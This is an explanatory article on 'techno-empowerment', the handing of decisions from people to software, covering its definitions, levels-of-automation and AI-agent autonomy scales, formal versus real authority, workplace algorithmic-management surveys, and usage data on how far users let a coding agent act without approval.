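# Techno-empowerment: handing decisions from people to machines, and when people accept it

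## What does techno-empowerment mean?

Techno-empowerment means giving an intelligent machine the power to make decisions that people used to make. A shop does this when its software reorders stock without asking the shop's buyer, as does a saver whose investment app makes trades and tells her afterwards. The term comes from management research. Artur Modliński, who leads a centre for artificial intelligence research at the University of Łódź in Poland, has used it since 2021 with a small group of co-authors, mostly in studies of whether consumers and employees will consent to this. By then, economists, psychologists and engineers had studied the same handover for decades under other names, mainly delegation and automation.

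Modliński and his co-authors have defined techno-empowerment in more than one way. Some of their definitions cover any influence a machine has on human decisions, while others cover only decisions that a person has handed over. The choice of definition determines which cases count as techno-empowerment and whether it makes sense to ask if people accept them.

### The word and its wordings

The term "techno-empowerment" was in print by October 2021, when it appeared among the keywords of *Applying ethology to design human-oriented technology*, an experiment on office assistants (Modliński and Gladden, 2021). The paper's bibliography lists two other manuscripts from that year with the word in their titles. In February 2023, Modliński grouped eight articles under the term in *The self-report presenting a description of scientific activities and achievements*, which he wrote for his habilitation,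 the Polish qualification above the doctorate (Modliński, 2023).

In the article that opens the series, published in 2022, Modliński and the management theorist Matthew Gladden compare a firm full of sensors, data and learning software to a cyborg, an organism with a technological part that extends what it can do in its environment. Gareth Morgan had described organizations through eight images, including the machine, the organism, the brain and the political system, and later writers added others, from a jazz performance to an ice hotel. Modliński and Gladden found none that suited such a firm.

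As Modliński summarises the article, an organization of this type uses technology to monitor its employees and extend their abilities, for example with wearable fatigue monitors, virtual reality training and decision-support software. Its structure is also split between tasks given to people and tasks given to machines, and the machines' part grows. Its remaining feature is techno-empowerment, which here includes both technology's influence on what employees and consumers decide and the granting of some decision-making autonomy to machines. Autonomy means the power to choose and act without asking anyone first, and people may grant it consciously or unconsciously. Modliński's example of an unconscious grant is a person who accepts an algorithm's suggestions without reflection.

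Most of the other wordings include the grant of decision-making power but leave out the influence. *The psychological and ethological antecedents of human consent to techno-empowerment of autonomous office assistants* (Modliński, 2023) describes transferring autonomy in decision-making to intelligent machines. *Techno-empowerment of Process Automation* (Modlinski, Kedziora and colleagues, 2024) describes entrusting technologies with autonomous decision-making. The plainest wording, "giving intelligent technology a decision-making power", opens a chapter by Modliński, Joanna Kedziora and Damian Kedziora in *Future Workscapes* (edited by Paliszkiewicz, Varoğlu and Kulykovets, 2025). Their examples are algorithms that order products or invest in stocks without human consent.

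Use of the term has not moved steadily towards the narrow sense. In *Harnessing Autonomous Technologies*, a magazine article for general readers, Modliński and Przegalińska-Skierkowska (2023) define it as the increasing importance of intelligent technologies in organizations and daily life. By that definition, a company would practise techno-empowerment by installing more chatbots, even if no chatbot decided anything. The habilitation series is equally broad in what it includes. In one of its experiments, 296 people priced a painting after being told that either a human or an artificial intelligence had made it. The result concerns how people value machine-made art, but nobody in the experiment handed a decision to a machine.

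### Influence or grant

Suppose software recommends that a personnel manager dismiss an employee, and she does. This is techno-empowerment under the wide definition if the recommendation swayed her, but not under the narrow one, because she had the authority to decide and made the decision herself.

Researchers need different evidence to show that a firm has granted a machine the power to decide than to show that the machine influences people's decisions. They can establish the first by checking what the system may do without approval. To establish the second, they have to compare what people decide when they see the machine's recommendation with what similar people decide when they do not. People can agree or refuse to let an assistant pay their bills, but they cannot agree to an influence they have not noticed. Most research on acceptance asks people how willing they would be to let a machine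 decide, so its results cannot show whether the same people would welcome or resist being steered by a recommendation.

The wide definition also covers too much. A price list influences a buyer's decisions and a speedometer influences a driver's, but hardly anyone would call either of them empowered. Defenders of the wide definition can fairly answer that the narrow one misses the most important cases, in which a person formally approves every decision but stopped reading them long ago. Those cases can be described without widening the definition. It is better to use "techno-empowerment" only for the grant of authority to a machine, and to describe the gap between approving and deciding with the terms "formal authority" and "real authority", which economists developed for human subordinates.

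### What the word takes from employee empowerment

The idea of techno-empowerment comes from employee empowerment. In one tradition, an organization empowers its staff by giving them resources, supportive leadership and the authority to make decisions. *Developing a Theoretical Model of Structural and Digital Empowerment in Technology Organizations* (2025) traces this structural view to Rosabeth Moss Kanter. Gretchen Spreitzer, in *Psychological Empowerment in the Workplace* (1995), instead treated empowerment as a state of mind with four dimensions. Meaning is the fit between the work and the worker's values, and competence is her belief that she can do the work well. Self-determination is her sense of choice in how she starts and carries out her tasks. Impact is her sense that what she does affects what happens in the organization.

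All four are strictly perceptions, so they apply to a machine only if it has experiences. In a looser sense, three of them have counterparts that an observer can check. Self-determination corresponds to the range of choices the machine may make without asking, impact to the difference those choices make to the outcome, and competence to the machine's measured accuracy. Accuracy, however, is a reason for granting power rather than part of the power itself. Meaning has no counterpart, since an invoice program, for example, has no values for its work to fit.

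Techno-empowerment therefore draws mainly on the structural tradition. Managers give employees more say partly in the hope that they will care more about their work. A machine is not motivated by having more authority, so the remaining reasons to give it more are speed, cost and the quality of the decisions.

In English, the compound can also mean the reverse, people gaining power through technology, as when a phone gives a farmer access to market prices. "Digital empowerment" often has that sense. Even the magazine article uses it once, in a sentence about call centres with chatbots: "Technology therefore empowers such companies to develop efficient solutions." The Polish version, *Człowiek a autonomiczne technologie* (2023), has no such sentence. Where the English text describes businesses as not ready to "harness" new technologies, the Polish has *uprawomocniać technologię*, roughly "to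 authorize technology". In the Polish wording, the machine clearly receives the power, which is the sense in Modliński's research.

### Automation, autonomy and advice

People can hand work to a machine without handing it a decision. Modliński and Przegalińska-Skierkowska illustrate the difference with an automatic gearbox, in which a computer changes gear the same way every time speed, oil temperature or engine revolutions reach a set value. They call such a device automatic, and use "autonomous" for a system that learns and bases later decisions on what it has learned.

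The chapter in *Future Workscapes* uses a different test of autonomy. It describes "autonomous finance", in which a person names an investment goal and an algorithm decides how to reach it. By this test, a system is autonomous if it chooses the way to a goal that someone else has set. This can give a different result from asking whether the system learns. A spam filter learns from every message its user marks, but it only sorts mail. A route planner may learn nothing during a trip, yet it chooses among thousands of ways to reach the driver's destination. The choice of path is the better test of who decides, because a system that only applies a fixed rule is carrying out a decision already made by whoever wrote the rule.

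Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that carries out routine office steps by operating computer programs as a clerk would. Modliński counts it as an important part of techno-empowerment because digital workers replace human ones, but replacing a worker may not hand the worker's decisions to the machine. When a bot pays every invoice whose number and amount match an order, the decision has moved from the clerk who used to judge invoices to the person who wrote the matching rule.

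A machine that advises leaves the decision with the person, whereas delegation hands the machine a whole decision or task. The same product can be used either way. Modliński notes that users of an office assistant may grant it autonomy or may use it for "verification-acceptance", checking each proposal before they let it through. A practical test is whether the action goes ahead if the person does nothing. If it does, the person has delegated it; otherwise, the machine was advising or asking. A bank transfer that goes out after 24 hours unless a clerk stops it is therefore delegation.

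### One invoice, four arrangements

Paying invoices is one of Modliński's examples of what an assistant might do on its user's behalf. In a hypothetical case, a small firm receives an invoice for 1,200 euros, due in thirty days, with 2 per cent (24 euros) off for paying within ten. The owner has set the assistant the goal of paying what the firm owes as cheaply as possible without emptying the account. But the supplier's bank details differ from those on its last invoice. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have sent the invoice.

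When the assistant has the least power, it suggests paying this week, and the clerk decides whether to make the transfer. With more power, it prepares the transfer but needs her approval before the money is sent, which is called human sign-off. Both arrangements let her check for the new bank details before any money moves. If the assistant pays and then tells her, she can still notice them, but she then has to try to get the money back. If it pays without telling her, she may not find out until she sees the month's bank statement or the real supplier sends a reminder.

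| Arrangement | If the clerk does nothing | Wide definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests paying | No payment | Techno-empowerment if the suggestion sways her | No |
| Asks before paying | No payment | Techno-empowerment if the proposal sways her | No |
| Pays and reports | The money goes out | Techno-empowerment | Yes |
| Pays silently | The money goes out | Techno-empowerment | Yes |

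Engineers have long graded steps like these on scales of automation. Under the narrow definition, techno-empowerment begins at the step from asking to paying, because the clerk then gives up her right to decide the individual case, though she may have lost control over it earlier.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal has the right to choose among several projects, and an agent can investigate them. The principal has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability *e*. If the principal learns, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent learns, she approves whatever he proposes, because choosing blindly could be ruinous and his interests partly overlap with hers. If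 neither learns anything, no project goes ahead. The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, even though the principal keeps the right to decide.

The clerk corresponds to the principal and the assistant to the agent. If she studies one invoice in ten closely enough to judge it, and the assistant always has the relevant facts, then *E* is 0.1, *e* is 1, and the assistant controls nine payments in ten, even though she signs all of them.

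Aghion and Tirole's model fits machines imperfectly. Its agent has to make an effort to learn, and he makes less effort when he expects the principal to overrule him, so close supervision discourages learning. Software reads every invoice whether or not anyone checks its work afterwards, so supervision doesn't have this drawback. But an agent in the model who has learned nothing proposes nothing, while a software assistant can make a confident proposal based on a forged invoice. A clerk who approves the proposal unread therefore can't assume that it is well informed.

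### Does a machine hold power at all?

Many people will object to the word "techno-empowerment" because power, as we ordinarily understand it, belongs to somebody who wants things and can get them. Software that pays invoices wants nothing and gains nothing from the payment, so whatever power the clerk lost must have gone to other people. Perhaps it went to the finance manager who set the spending limit, or to the vendor whose next update will change how the software reads an invoice.

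Research on human employees lends the objection some support. The introduction to a contribution by Albano and Curzi on autonomy at work summarizes several studies in which employers gave staff more autonomy, supervising and prescribing less, but kept control by setting objectives and evaluating results. Modliński's own account of the cyborg organization also lends the objection some support. He lists among such an organization's weaknesses the risk that outsiders intent on sabotage or theft take over a firm that runs on autonomous algorithms. If intruders can seize the firm's power to decide by seizing its software, then people seem to hold that power through the software.

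The objection succeeds for automation, as the bot with its matching rule showed, but it is weaker for autonomy. When the assistant weighs a 24-euro discount against the cash in the account and a changed bank number, the finance manager has not decided to pay this invoice today. She may not know that the invoice exists, and she could not always have predicted the outcome from the goal she set. The vendor has not decided it either. Real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense depends on whose choice prevails, and here that choice is the assistant's output. The manager's power to withdraw the permission tomorrow does not support the objection, because she could do the same to a human clerk, and we would still say that the clerk had been deciding until then.

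The best reply, then, is that the machine has no power in the sense of a will it can impose, but it can still control particular decisions. The objection keeps some force, because the term "techno-empowerment" draws attention to control passing from the clerk to the machine and away from control passing to the people who configure it. Most real cases will involve some of each. In *Beyond cyborgs*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2025) want researchers to look beyond the single machine. They ask where artificial intelligence operates, and coin the word "cybork" for the system of human and technical actions and interactions in which it works.

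How much a person lets the machine decide depends largely on how they word the goal. If the owner tells the assistant to pay every matching invoice on its due date, she leaves it almost nothing to decide. If she tells it to keep the firm's costs down, it can decide when and in what order to pay invoices and, in a month when cash is short, which supplier has to wait.

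## How is a machine's share of a decision measured?

Most published measures of a machine's share of a decision are scales that grade what the machine may do without a person's approval. An engineer or researcher can place a system on the scale by looking at how it works, without needing data on outcomes. Finding out how often the machine's choice prevails over a person's requires examining individual decisions, because the grade does not show this.

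### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control distant submersibles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it alone. Engineers could not yet build fully autonomous undersea robots, so they had to choose which parts of a task to give the computer and how the operator would take them back. Sheridan's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was then developing an arm that an operator could program to unscrew a nut. The computer repeated the recorded movements until the nut came free, and the operator could resume control at any moment by pulling a control stick or pressing a stop button.

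Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the levels in the form that most later writers use. In paraphrase, they are:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts unaided |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
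| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Of the four ways to pay an invoice, suggesting the payment is level 4, asking before paying is level 5, paying and then reporting it is level 7, and paying silently is level 8 or higher. A transfer that goes out after 24 hours unless the clerk stops it is level 6, the lowest level of techno-empowerment in the narrow sense.

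The numbers rank the levels but do not measure the distances between them. Level 8 is not twice as much automation as level 4, and an average of several levels has no clear meaning. Different steps on the scale also change different things. From level 2 to level 4, the person sees fewer options. Between levels 5 and 6, her silence goes from counting as refusal to counting as consent. From level 7 to level 9, the computer's power over the decision stays the same, but she is told less about it. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

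### A separate scale for each function

The 2000 model divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Parasuraman and colleagues grade each one separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. A program that reads invoices, compares the bank details with earlier ones and flags a mismatch scores high on gathering and analysis, but leaves choosing and acting to the clerk. A banking system that sends the transfers the clerk has selected scores high only on acting. A single overall score would obscure this difference in what the clerk relies on each product to do.

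Separate grades for analysis and choosing also help show where the program influences a decision. If the program labels suppliers "safe" or "suspicious" and the clerk pays every supplier labelled safe, she formally makes every choice, but the program's analysis has largely determined it. An auditor who sees a high grade for analysis and a low one for choosing knows to examine the analysis, but can't learn from the grades how often the label changed the clerk's mind.

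The model is meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far. Its main criteria are the mental workload of the people who work with the system, their awareness of what is going on, their complacency about checking the machine, and the loss of their skills. Designers then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. For example, they might fully automate information gathering but leave the choice to a person if a mistake would be serious.

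Some evidence supports these concerns. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023), in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, cite a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled the results of earlier studies. As automation increased, people experienced less workload, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed.

The four grades do not distinguish a machine that follows a fixed rule from one that makes a choice. A bot that pays every matching invoice can score as high on choosing as an assistant that weighs a discount against the cash in the account, because in both cases no person chooses at the moment of payment.

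### Goals, vetoes and reversals

Systems at the same level can leave staff with very different amounts of control. Suppose a bookshop, a furniture shop and a travel agency all use level 7 software, which refunds customers and then informs the staff. At the bookshop, a clerk can reverse a refund within two weeks. The furniture shop's staff cannot reverse refunds, but their manager sets the software's goals and spending limit every morning. At the travel agency, the software's vendor sets the goals and limits, and the staff can neither change them nor reverse a refund.

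Grading the four functions separately answers part of this objection. If a machine picks the outcome but a person must release the money, the machine gets a high grade for choosing and a low one for acting, which shows that the person has a veto. But the scales don't cover the right to set goals or the right to reverse an action, because people set goals before the machine gathers information and reverse decisions after it has acted. Any description of the system needs to list these rights separately.

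The human-factors researcher David Kaber has questioned whether frameworks of this kind are useful to designers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replies that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can address some of Kaber's concerns. This is a limited defence. A simpler version is easier to apply, but a designer who wants to know, for example, who may reverse a refund needs a more elaborate one.

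The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl recount that he replaces the single line with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, so a system can be high on both. The bookshop comes closer to being high on both than the travel agency, because its software settles every refund on its own, but the clerk can still undo any of them.

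Sadeghian and Hassenzahl doubt that this solves the problem, because Shneiderman relies on people to watch the machine and step in. People are poor at monitoring for long periods because they get bored and tired, and they also lose the skills they would need to take over. When an automated car reaches its limits, for example, the driver may have only a few seconds to understand the traffic and make the right manoeuvre. The bookshop clerk has two weeks to reverse a refund, but this gives her little control if she never opens the list.

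They also argue that levels of automation are insufficient when a machine's role and goals differ from the user's, as when a robot teaches or supervises people. A scale that divides one task between a person and a machine does not describe that relationship. This limitation matters less for refunds, where the clerk and the software work on the same task, than for software that assigns the clerk her work.

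### Grading by the user's role

Newer scales cover AI agents, software that uses an AI model to take actions such as browsing the web, running code or filling in forms. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement. They grade autonomy by the role left to the user, and illustrate all five roles with the same example, a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

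At level 1, the user is an *operator*. She plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page. The agent does only what she has requested or approved. At level 2, she is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work. She can change the agent's work directly and take over any part of it.

At level 3, she is a *consultant*. The agent leads the work and asks for her preferences and expert knowledge. She can pause it, comment and request changes, but she may be unable to edit its output or take over. At level 4, she is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it cannot continue, needs a password, or reaches an action that requires her consent. She can list such actions in advance. At level 5, she is an *observer* with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

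This scale shows more about the user's rights than the ten levels do, because each role comes with particular means of control. It also separates autonomy from ability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. In their terms, it has low agency because it can do few things, but high autonomy because nobody is involved while it works.

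Developers of other frameworks have begun to use the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts all five roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. However, its summary describes the observer as able only to monitor and leaves out the off-switch. The word "consultant" also causes confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify agents, includes an older scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the consultant and does substantive work only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent takes the initiative. A company that reports using AI "at the consultant level" could therefore mean either one.

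The roles do not show how many decisions the machine makes. Two purchasing agents can both have the user as approver, even if one needs approval for anything above 10 euros and the other only above 10,000 euros. The approver may not be human, because Feng and colleagues count any person or AI system that makes the initial request as a user. If one agent approves another's purchases, the purchasing agent is at level 4 even though no person has approved anything. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that bored users may approve actions without proper attention, and leave open how designers could prevent this.

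Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". Testers first give the agent a set of tasks and no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, they place it at level 5. If it fails, they let a user approve or reject its actions, then offer advice, and keep increasing the help until the agent succeeds. The least help it needs to succeed determines its level.

The procedure is still a sketch, and it does not fully separate autonomy from ability. An agent may fail the first round because its designers made it wait for approval, or because it can't do the work alone. Both kinds of agent could end up at level 4, but only the first kind's level reflects a decision about authority. An agent that normally consults its user but carries on when nobody answers could pass the first round and count as fully autonomous. Testers would have to record why an agent needed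 help as well as how much it needed.

### Decision authority in the workplace

A clerk's control over a machine's output depends partly on her supervisor. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) proposes a questionnaire about such arrangements, the Workplace Augmentation Design Index. Eight of its 36 items concern "decision authority allocation", meaning how a firm whose staff work with AI divides the right to make decisions.

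These items cover whether frontline staff may act on AI output on their own, whether the output goes to them or to a supervisor, and how the firm settles cases where a person disagrees with the AI's output. They also cover whether workers help decide which tasks the AI takes on, and whether they have representatives on a body that oversees its use. One sample item reads "Frontline workers can act on AI recommendations without supervisor approval". Another measures whether workers feel they have the authority in practice to use their own judgment.

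In each firm, a senior manager and three to five workers would complete the questionnaire, mostly by marking their agreement on a seven-point scale. Espinal Maya draws on Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, and treats the gap between managers' and workers' scores as a result in its own right. If a manager reports that clerks may overrule the software, and the clerks report that they cannot, the clerks have formal authority but not real authority. But the formula uses only the size of the gap, so it would give the same result if the clerks had more freedom than their manager knew.

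The questionnaire measures how workers and supervisors share authority more than how people and machines share it. If a firm lets its clerks act immediately on every AI recommendation, and they do so without reading the files, its staff could truthfully give it a high score on the sample item about supervisor approval, even though the software controls nearly every outcome. The item about using one's own judgment is more relevant, but a clerk who follows the machine out of habit may still feel free to disagree with it. The scores are also relative to those of other firms in the sample, so they cannot show what fraction of decisions a machine makes.

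Espinal Maya acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the questionnaire in the field. The working paper calls it "literature-validated", meaning its items come from earlier questionnaires and published theory. Only answers from real workplaces can show whether the items measure decision authority reliably.

In the proposed validation, eight to ten experts would first judge the questionnaire's items, and researchers would then conduct interviews in ten firms. Next, thirty firms would complete the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, to test whether their answers are stable. In a sample of at least 200 firms, researchers would check whether the answers fall into the five intended groups, one of which is decision authority. They would also test whether the scores help predict revenue per worker after accounting for technology, workforce, sector and firm size.

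The working paper includes data from a Colombian survey of 6,799 manufacturing firms in 2019 and 2020. Espinal Maya compares 55 sectors on their use of performance indicators, targets, bonuses and promotion on merit. In the quarter of sectors that scored highest on these practices, 36.9 per cent of firms were innovators, against 16.8 per cent in the lowest quarter. These data do not validate the questionnaire, because none of the practices shows who may act on a machine's output.

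Espinal Maya also calls decision authority the "binding constraint" on making workplaces human-centred, partly because so few studies deal with it. Espinal Maya counts 14 such studies out of 120 in one place and 9 in another. Either number shows a gap in the research, but that gap doesn't show that decision authority is what holds firms back.

### Counting decisions: an invented refund desk

Records of individual decisions can show what these instruments leave out. For example, an online shop might receive 1,000 refund requests in a month. Its software settles 700 on its own, which average 20 euros. It refers the other 300, which average 200 euros, to a clerk and recommends an outcome for each, and the clerk changes 6 of those recommendations.

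On the ten-level scale, the 700 small requests are at level 7 if the software reports what it has done. The 300 referred ones are at level 5, because the software needs the clerk's approval to carry out its recommendation. The weighted average is 6.4, but rounding it to level 6 would describe a system that acts unless someone vetoes it in time, and the shop handles no request that way. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the clerk is an approver, and she would still be one if the software referred only three requests a month. Counting gives a more detailed picture:

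| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the machine settles alone | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
| Value of the requests it settles alone | 14,000 of 74,000 euros | 19% |
| Referred requests in which the clerk keeps its recommendation | 294 of 300 | 98% |
| All outcomes that match its choice | 994 of 1,000 | 99.4% |

The shop could truthfully report either that the machine makes 70 per cent of its refund decisions or that people decide on 81 per cent of the money. The choice of unit matters because firms tend to give machines many small decisions and keep the large ones for people. The 99.4 per cent figure does not prove that people decide almost nothing, because the clerk may have studied all 300 files for herself and reached the same conclusion as the software in 294 of them, as she would if most refund requests were easy to judge.

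To distinguish agreement from deference, the shop needs a blind comparison, in which clerks judge referred requests without seeing the machine's recommendation. Suppose this shows that they would have differed from the machine in 45 of the 300 cases, including the 6 they changed. They would have reached the same outcome in the other 255 without the software. The machine therefore changed the outcome in 39 cases, or 13 per cent of those it referred.

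These 39 cases also show who has real authority at the refund desk, which depends on whose choice prevails when the choices differ. The machine's choice prevailed in 39 of 45 such cases, or 87 per cent. If the 39 requests were of average value, they were worth 7,800 euros. That would raise the amount the machine controlled from the 14,000 euros it settled alone to 21,800 euros, or from 19 to 29 per cent of the total.

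A blind comparison is hard to run because a clerk cannot judge a case afresh once she has seen the recommendation. She could record her own decision before looking, which would identify the decisions she changed, but having committed herself, she might be less willing to change her mind. A second clerk could judge the same cases without seeing the recommendation, but two clerks will sometimes disagree even when no machine is involved, so the shop would also have to measure how often they do.

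The shop could instead store every recommendation but hide it from clerks in a random half of the referred cases. With the numbers above, clerks would choose differently from the machine about 15 per cent of the time when its recommendation was hidden and 2 per cent when it was shown. The 13-percentage-point difference estimates the recommendations' overall effect on decisions, but it does not show which decisions they changed. One month's data would give only a rough estimate, because with 150 requests in each half, the margin of error would put the effect anywhere from roughly 7 to 19 points.

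These figures don't measure whether the machine improved the decisions. In the 39 cases where it changed the clerk's decision, it may have corrected a mistake or replaced a sound judgment, and the shop would have to review the files to find out. The comparison also leaves out the 700 requests that the software settled alone. Clerks might have decided nearly all of them the same way, so the shop should also have clerks judge a sample of these requests without seeing the software's decisions.

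The shop also needs to know who decides which requests reach the clerk. A manager who sets the software to refer everything above 100 euros has limited its authority, but software that refers only the cases it rates as uncertain helps to set its own limits. Feng and colleagues list a version of this problem as open, since an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. An update that made the software rate fewer cases as uncertain could raise its share from 70 to 90 per cent of requests without anyone at the shop deciding to give it more power.

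## How far have workplaces let machines decide?

Many workplaces now use software to assign, monitor and assess work, but researchers know much less about how often that software makes decisions without a manager's approval. Official surveys record which tools managers say their firms provide, or which tools workers say affect them. AI companies' records of what users let the software do are closer to a count of decisions, but they mostly concern programming.

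### What managers report

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* defines algorithmic management as the use of technology to automate all or part of a task that human managers traditionally did. The managers reported which of 15 algorithmic management tools their firms provided. Four of the tools instruct workers, for example by allocating shifts or assigning clients. Seven monitor them, recording anything from their hours to the tone of their emails. The other four set targets, reward good performance, punish poor performance and rank workers on a leaderboard.

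In the United States, 90 per cent of firms had at least one of these tools, compared with an average of 79 per cent in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76 per cent of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often had three to five.

European firms were about twice as likely to have tools that instruct workers (69 per cent) or monitor them (67 per cent) as tools that evaluate them (35 per cent). Across all six countries, 23 per cent of firms had software for rewarding good work and 14 per cent had software for sanctioning poor work. Outside the United States, where evaluation tools are also very common, firms have been slower to use software in decisions that could lead to someone losing pay or a job.

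These percentages don't measure how much the software decides. The OECD's definition includes tools that only collect data about workers, so a firm whose only tool records when staff arrive counts as an adopter. A firm whose software draws up the rota and sends it to staff without a manager reading it also counts. The OECD attributes the high adoption rates to its broad definition, and its brief gives no figure for decisions made without a manager.

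The managers' opinions of the tools offer some indirect evidence. Sixty per cent said the tools had improved their decisions, partly because the managers had more autonomy in making them. That would fit software that mostly advises, but also software that has taken over the rota and left managers free for decisions they care about more. Among managers whose firms use the tools, 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision turned out to be wrong. This could happen because the software acts alone, but the same question can arise when a manager follows bad advice.

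Managers can also report what their firm has installed more reliably than how staff use it. Nearly 90 per cent said their firm had at least one measure for governing the tools, such as guidelines, audits or consultation with workers. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that management's rules take effect only to the extent that they become part of everyday practice. For example, a guideline may require a supervisor to check every rota, but she may publish them all without reading them.

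### Why the surveys disagree

De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025), in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament, compared the OECD's results with three other surveys from 2024. These were the European Working Conditions Survey, the Eurobarometer opinion survey and ESENER, a survey of firms about health and safety risks. The four produced very different estimates of how common algorithmic management is:

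| Survey | Unit counted | European Union | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Working Conditions Survey | Workers | 42.3% | 38.1% | 47.3% |
| Eurobarometer | Workers | 51.3% | 47.5% | 52.8% |
| ESENER | Firms | 14.5% | 16.5% | 7.7% |
| OECD survey | Firms | 79% (four countries) | 78% | 76% |

Part of the gap arises because some surveys count firms and others count workers. A firm with 1,000 employees counts once in a survey of firms, but its staff make up a large share of a survey of workers. In ESENER, 28 per cent of large firms used algorithmic management, against 13 per cent of the smallest, so the many small firms lower the average across firms. A firm may also use a tool on only some of its staff.

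This cannot explain why two surveys of firms, ESENER and the OECD's, put Italy at 7.7 and 76 per cent respectively. De Micheli and colleagues think the likely reason is the OECD's broader wording. ESENER asked firms whether they used "machines, systems or computers" to monitor performance, while the OECD asked about software that partly or fully automates monitoring. Country rankings also differ between surveys. Denmark has the highest share of affected workers in the European Working Conditions Survey, at 70.1 per cent, but its 47 per cent in the Eurobarometer is below the European average.

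*Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a report by the EU agency Eurofound, comes closer to measuring who decides. It uses only employees' answers to the agency's 2024 European Working Conditions Survey. A computer program monitors the performance of 19 per cent of these employees, allocates tasks to 18 per cent and determines the working hours of 10 per cent.

These figures are hard to reconcile with De Micheli and colleagues' 42.3 per cent, which comes from the same survey. The shares for the three functions add up to 47 per cent, so together they could cover 42.3 per cent of employees only if few were subject to more than one. Many probably are, because finance, information and communications, and transport report both the most monitoring and the most task allocation. The 42.3 per cent therefore probably rests on a wider set of questions. Eurofound's separate figures for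 each function are more useful here, because allocating tasks and setting hours are at least decisions.

We cannot tell even from the 10 per cent figure how many employees have their hours set by software alone. De Micheli and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In *AI-assisted* management, the software supplies information and the manager decides. In *AI-augmented* management, the software might propose a set of shifts, which the manager reviews and approves. In *AI-automated* management, the software carries out the managerial task with little or no human intervention. An employee who receives her shifts on her phone cannot easily tell whether a manager approved them, so she may report that a program determines her hours even when one did. Other employees may not know that their firm uses such software. The true share could therefore be above or below 10 per cent.

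De Micheli and colleagues conclude from their review of earlier research that many of the systems in use do not fully automate decisions, but mostly assist managers or handle situations whose parameters someone has defined in advance. This is the most direct official answer to how far workplaces have let machines decide, though it is a judgment about the literature rather than a count. The predefined situations resemble the bot that pays every matching invoice, where the person who wrote the rule made the decision.

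All four surveys are about managing staff. They leave out decisions about customers and patients, such as whether to grant a loan, pay an insurance claim or renew a prescription.

### A schedule without breaks

Some decisions at work happen without a manager having a chance to approve each one, even if a manager approved the system that makes them. In research by the EU's workplace safety agency, cited by De Micheli and colleagues, 52 per cent of workers said that digital technologies determined the speed of their work. In logistics, software that continuously monitors how fast staff pick items and when they take breaks can remove their control over their pace.

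De Micheli and colleagues also describe a Swedish transport case in which software scheduled pick-ups and drop-offs. The software optimised the rides, but the schedules did not allow for workers' basic needs, including time to eat and use the toilet, and the workers became more stressed.

Having a dispatcher approve each day's schedule might not have prevented this, because a missing lunch break is easy to overlook in a list of rides and times. If nobody had told the software to leave time for breaks, the people who set its goal had in effect decided the matter, perhaps without realising it. The remedy would be to change the goal, because someone checking the same list again would probably miss the same thing.

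### What users let agents do

Unlike surveys of tools, records of use can show whether a person approved an action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude, the company's AI model. Some come from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and the rest come from the interface other companies use to build Claude into their own products.

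Claude Code starts at level 5, because its default settings require the user to approve each action. A user can delegate by switching on automatic approval, after which the agent acts unless she stops it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions fully automated approval in about 20 per cent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic found that users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

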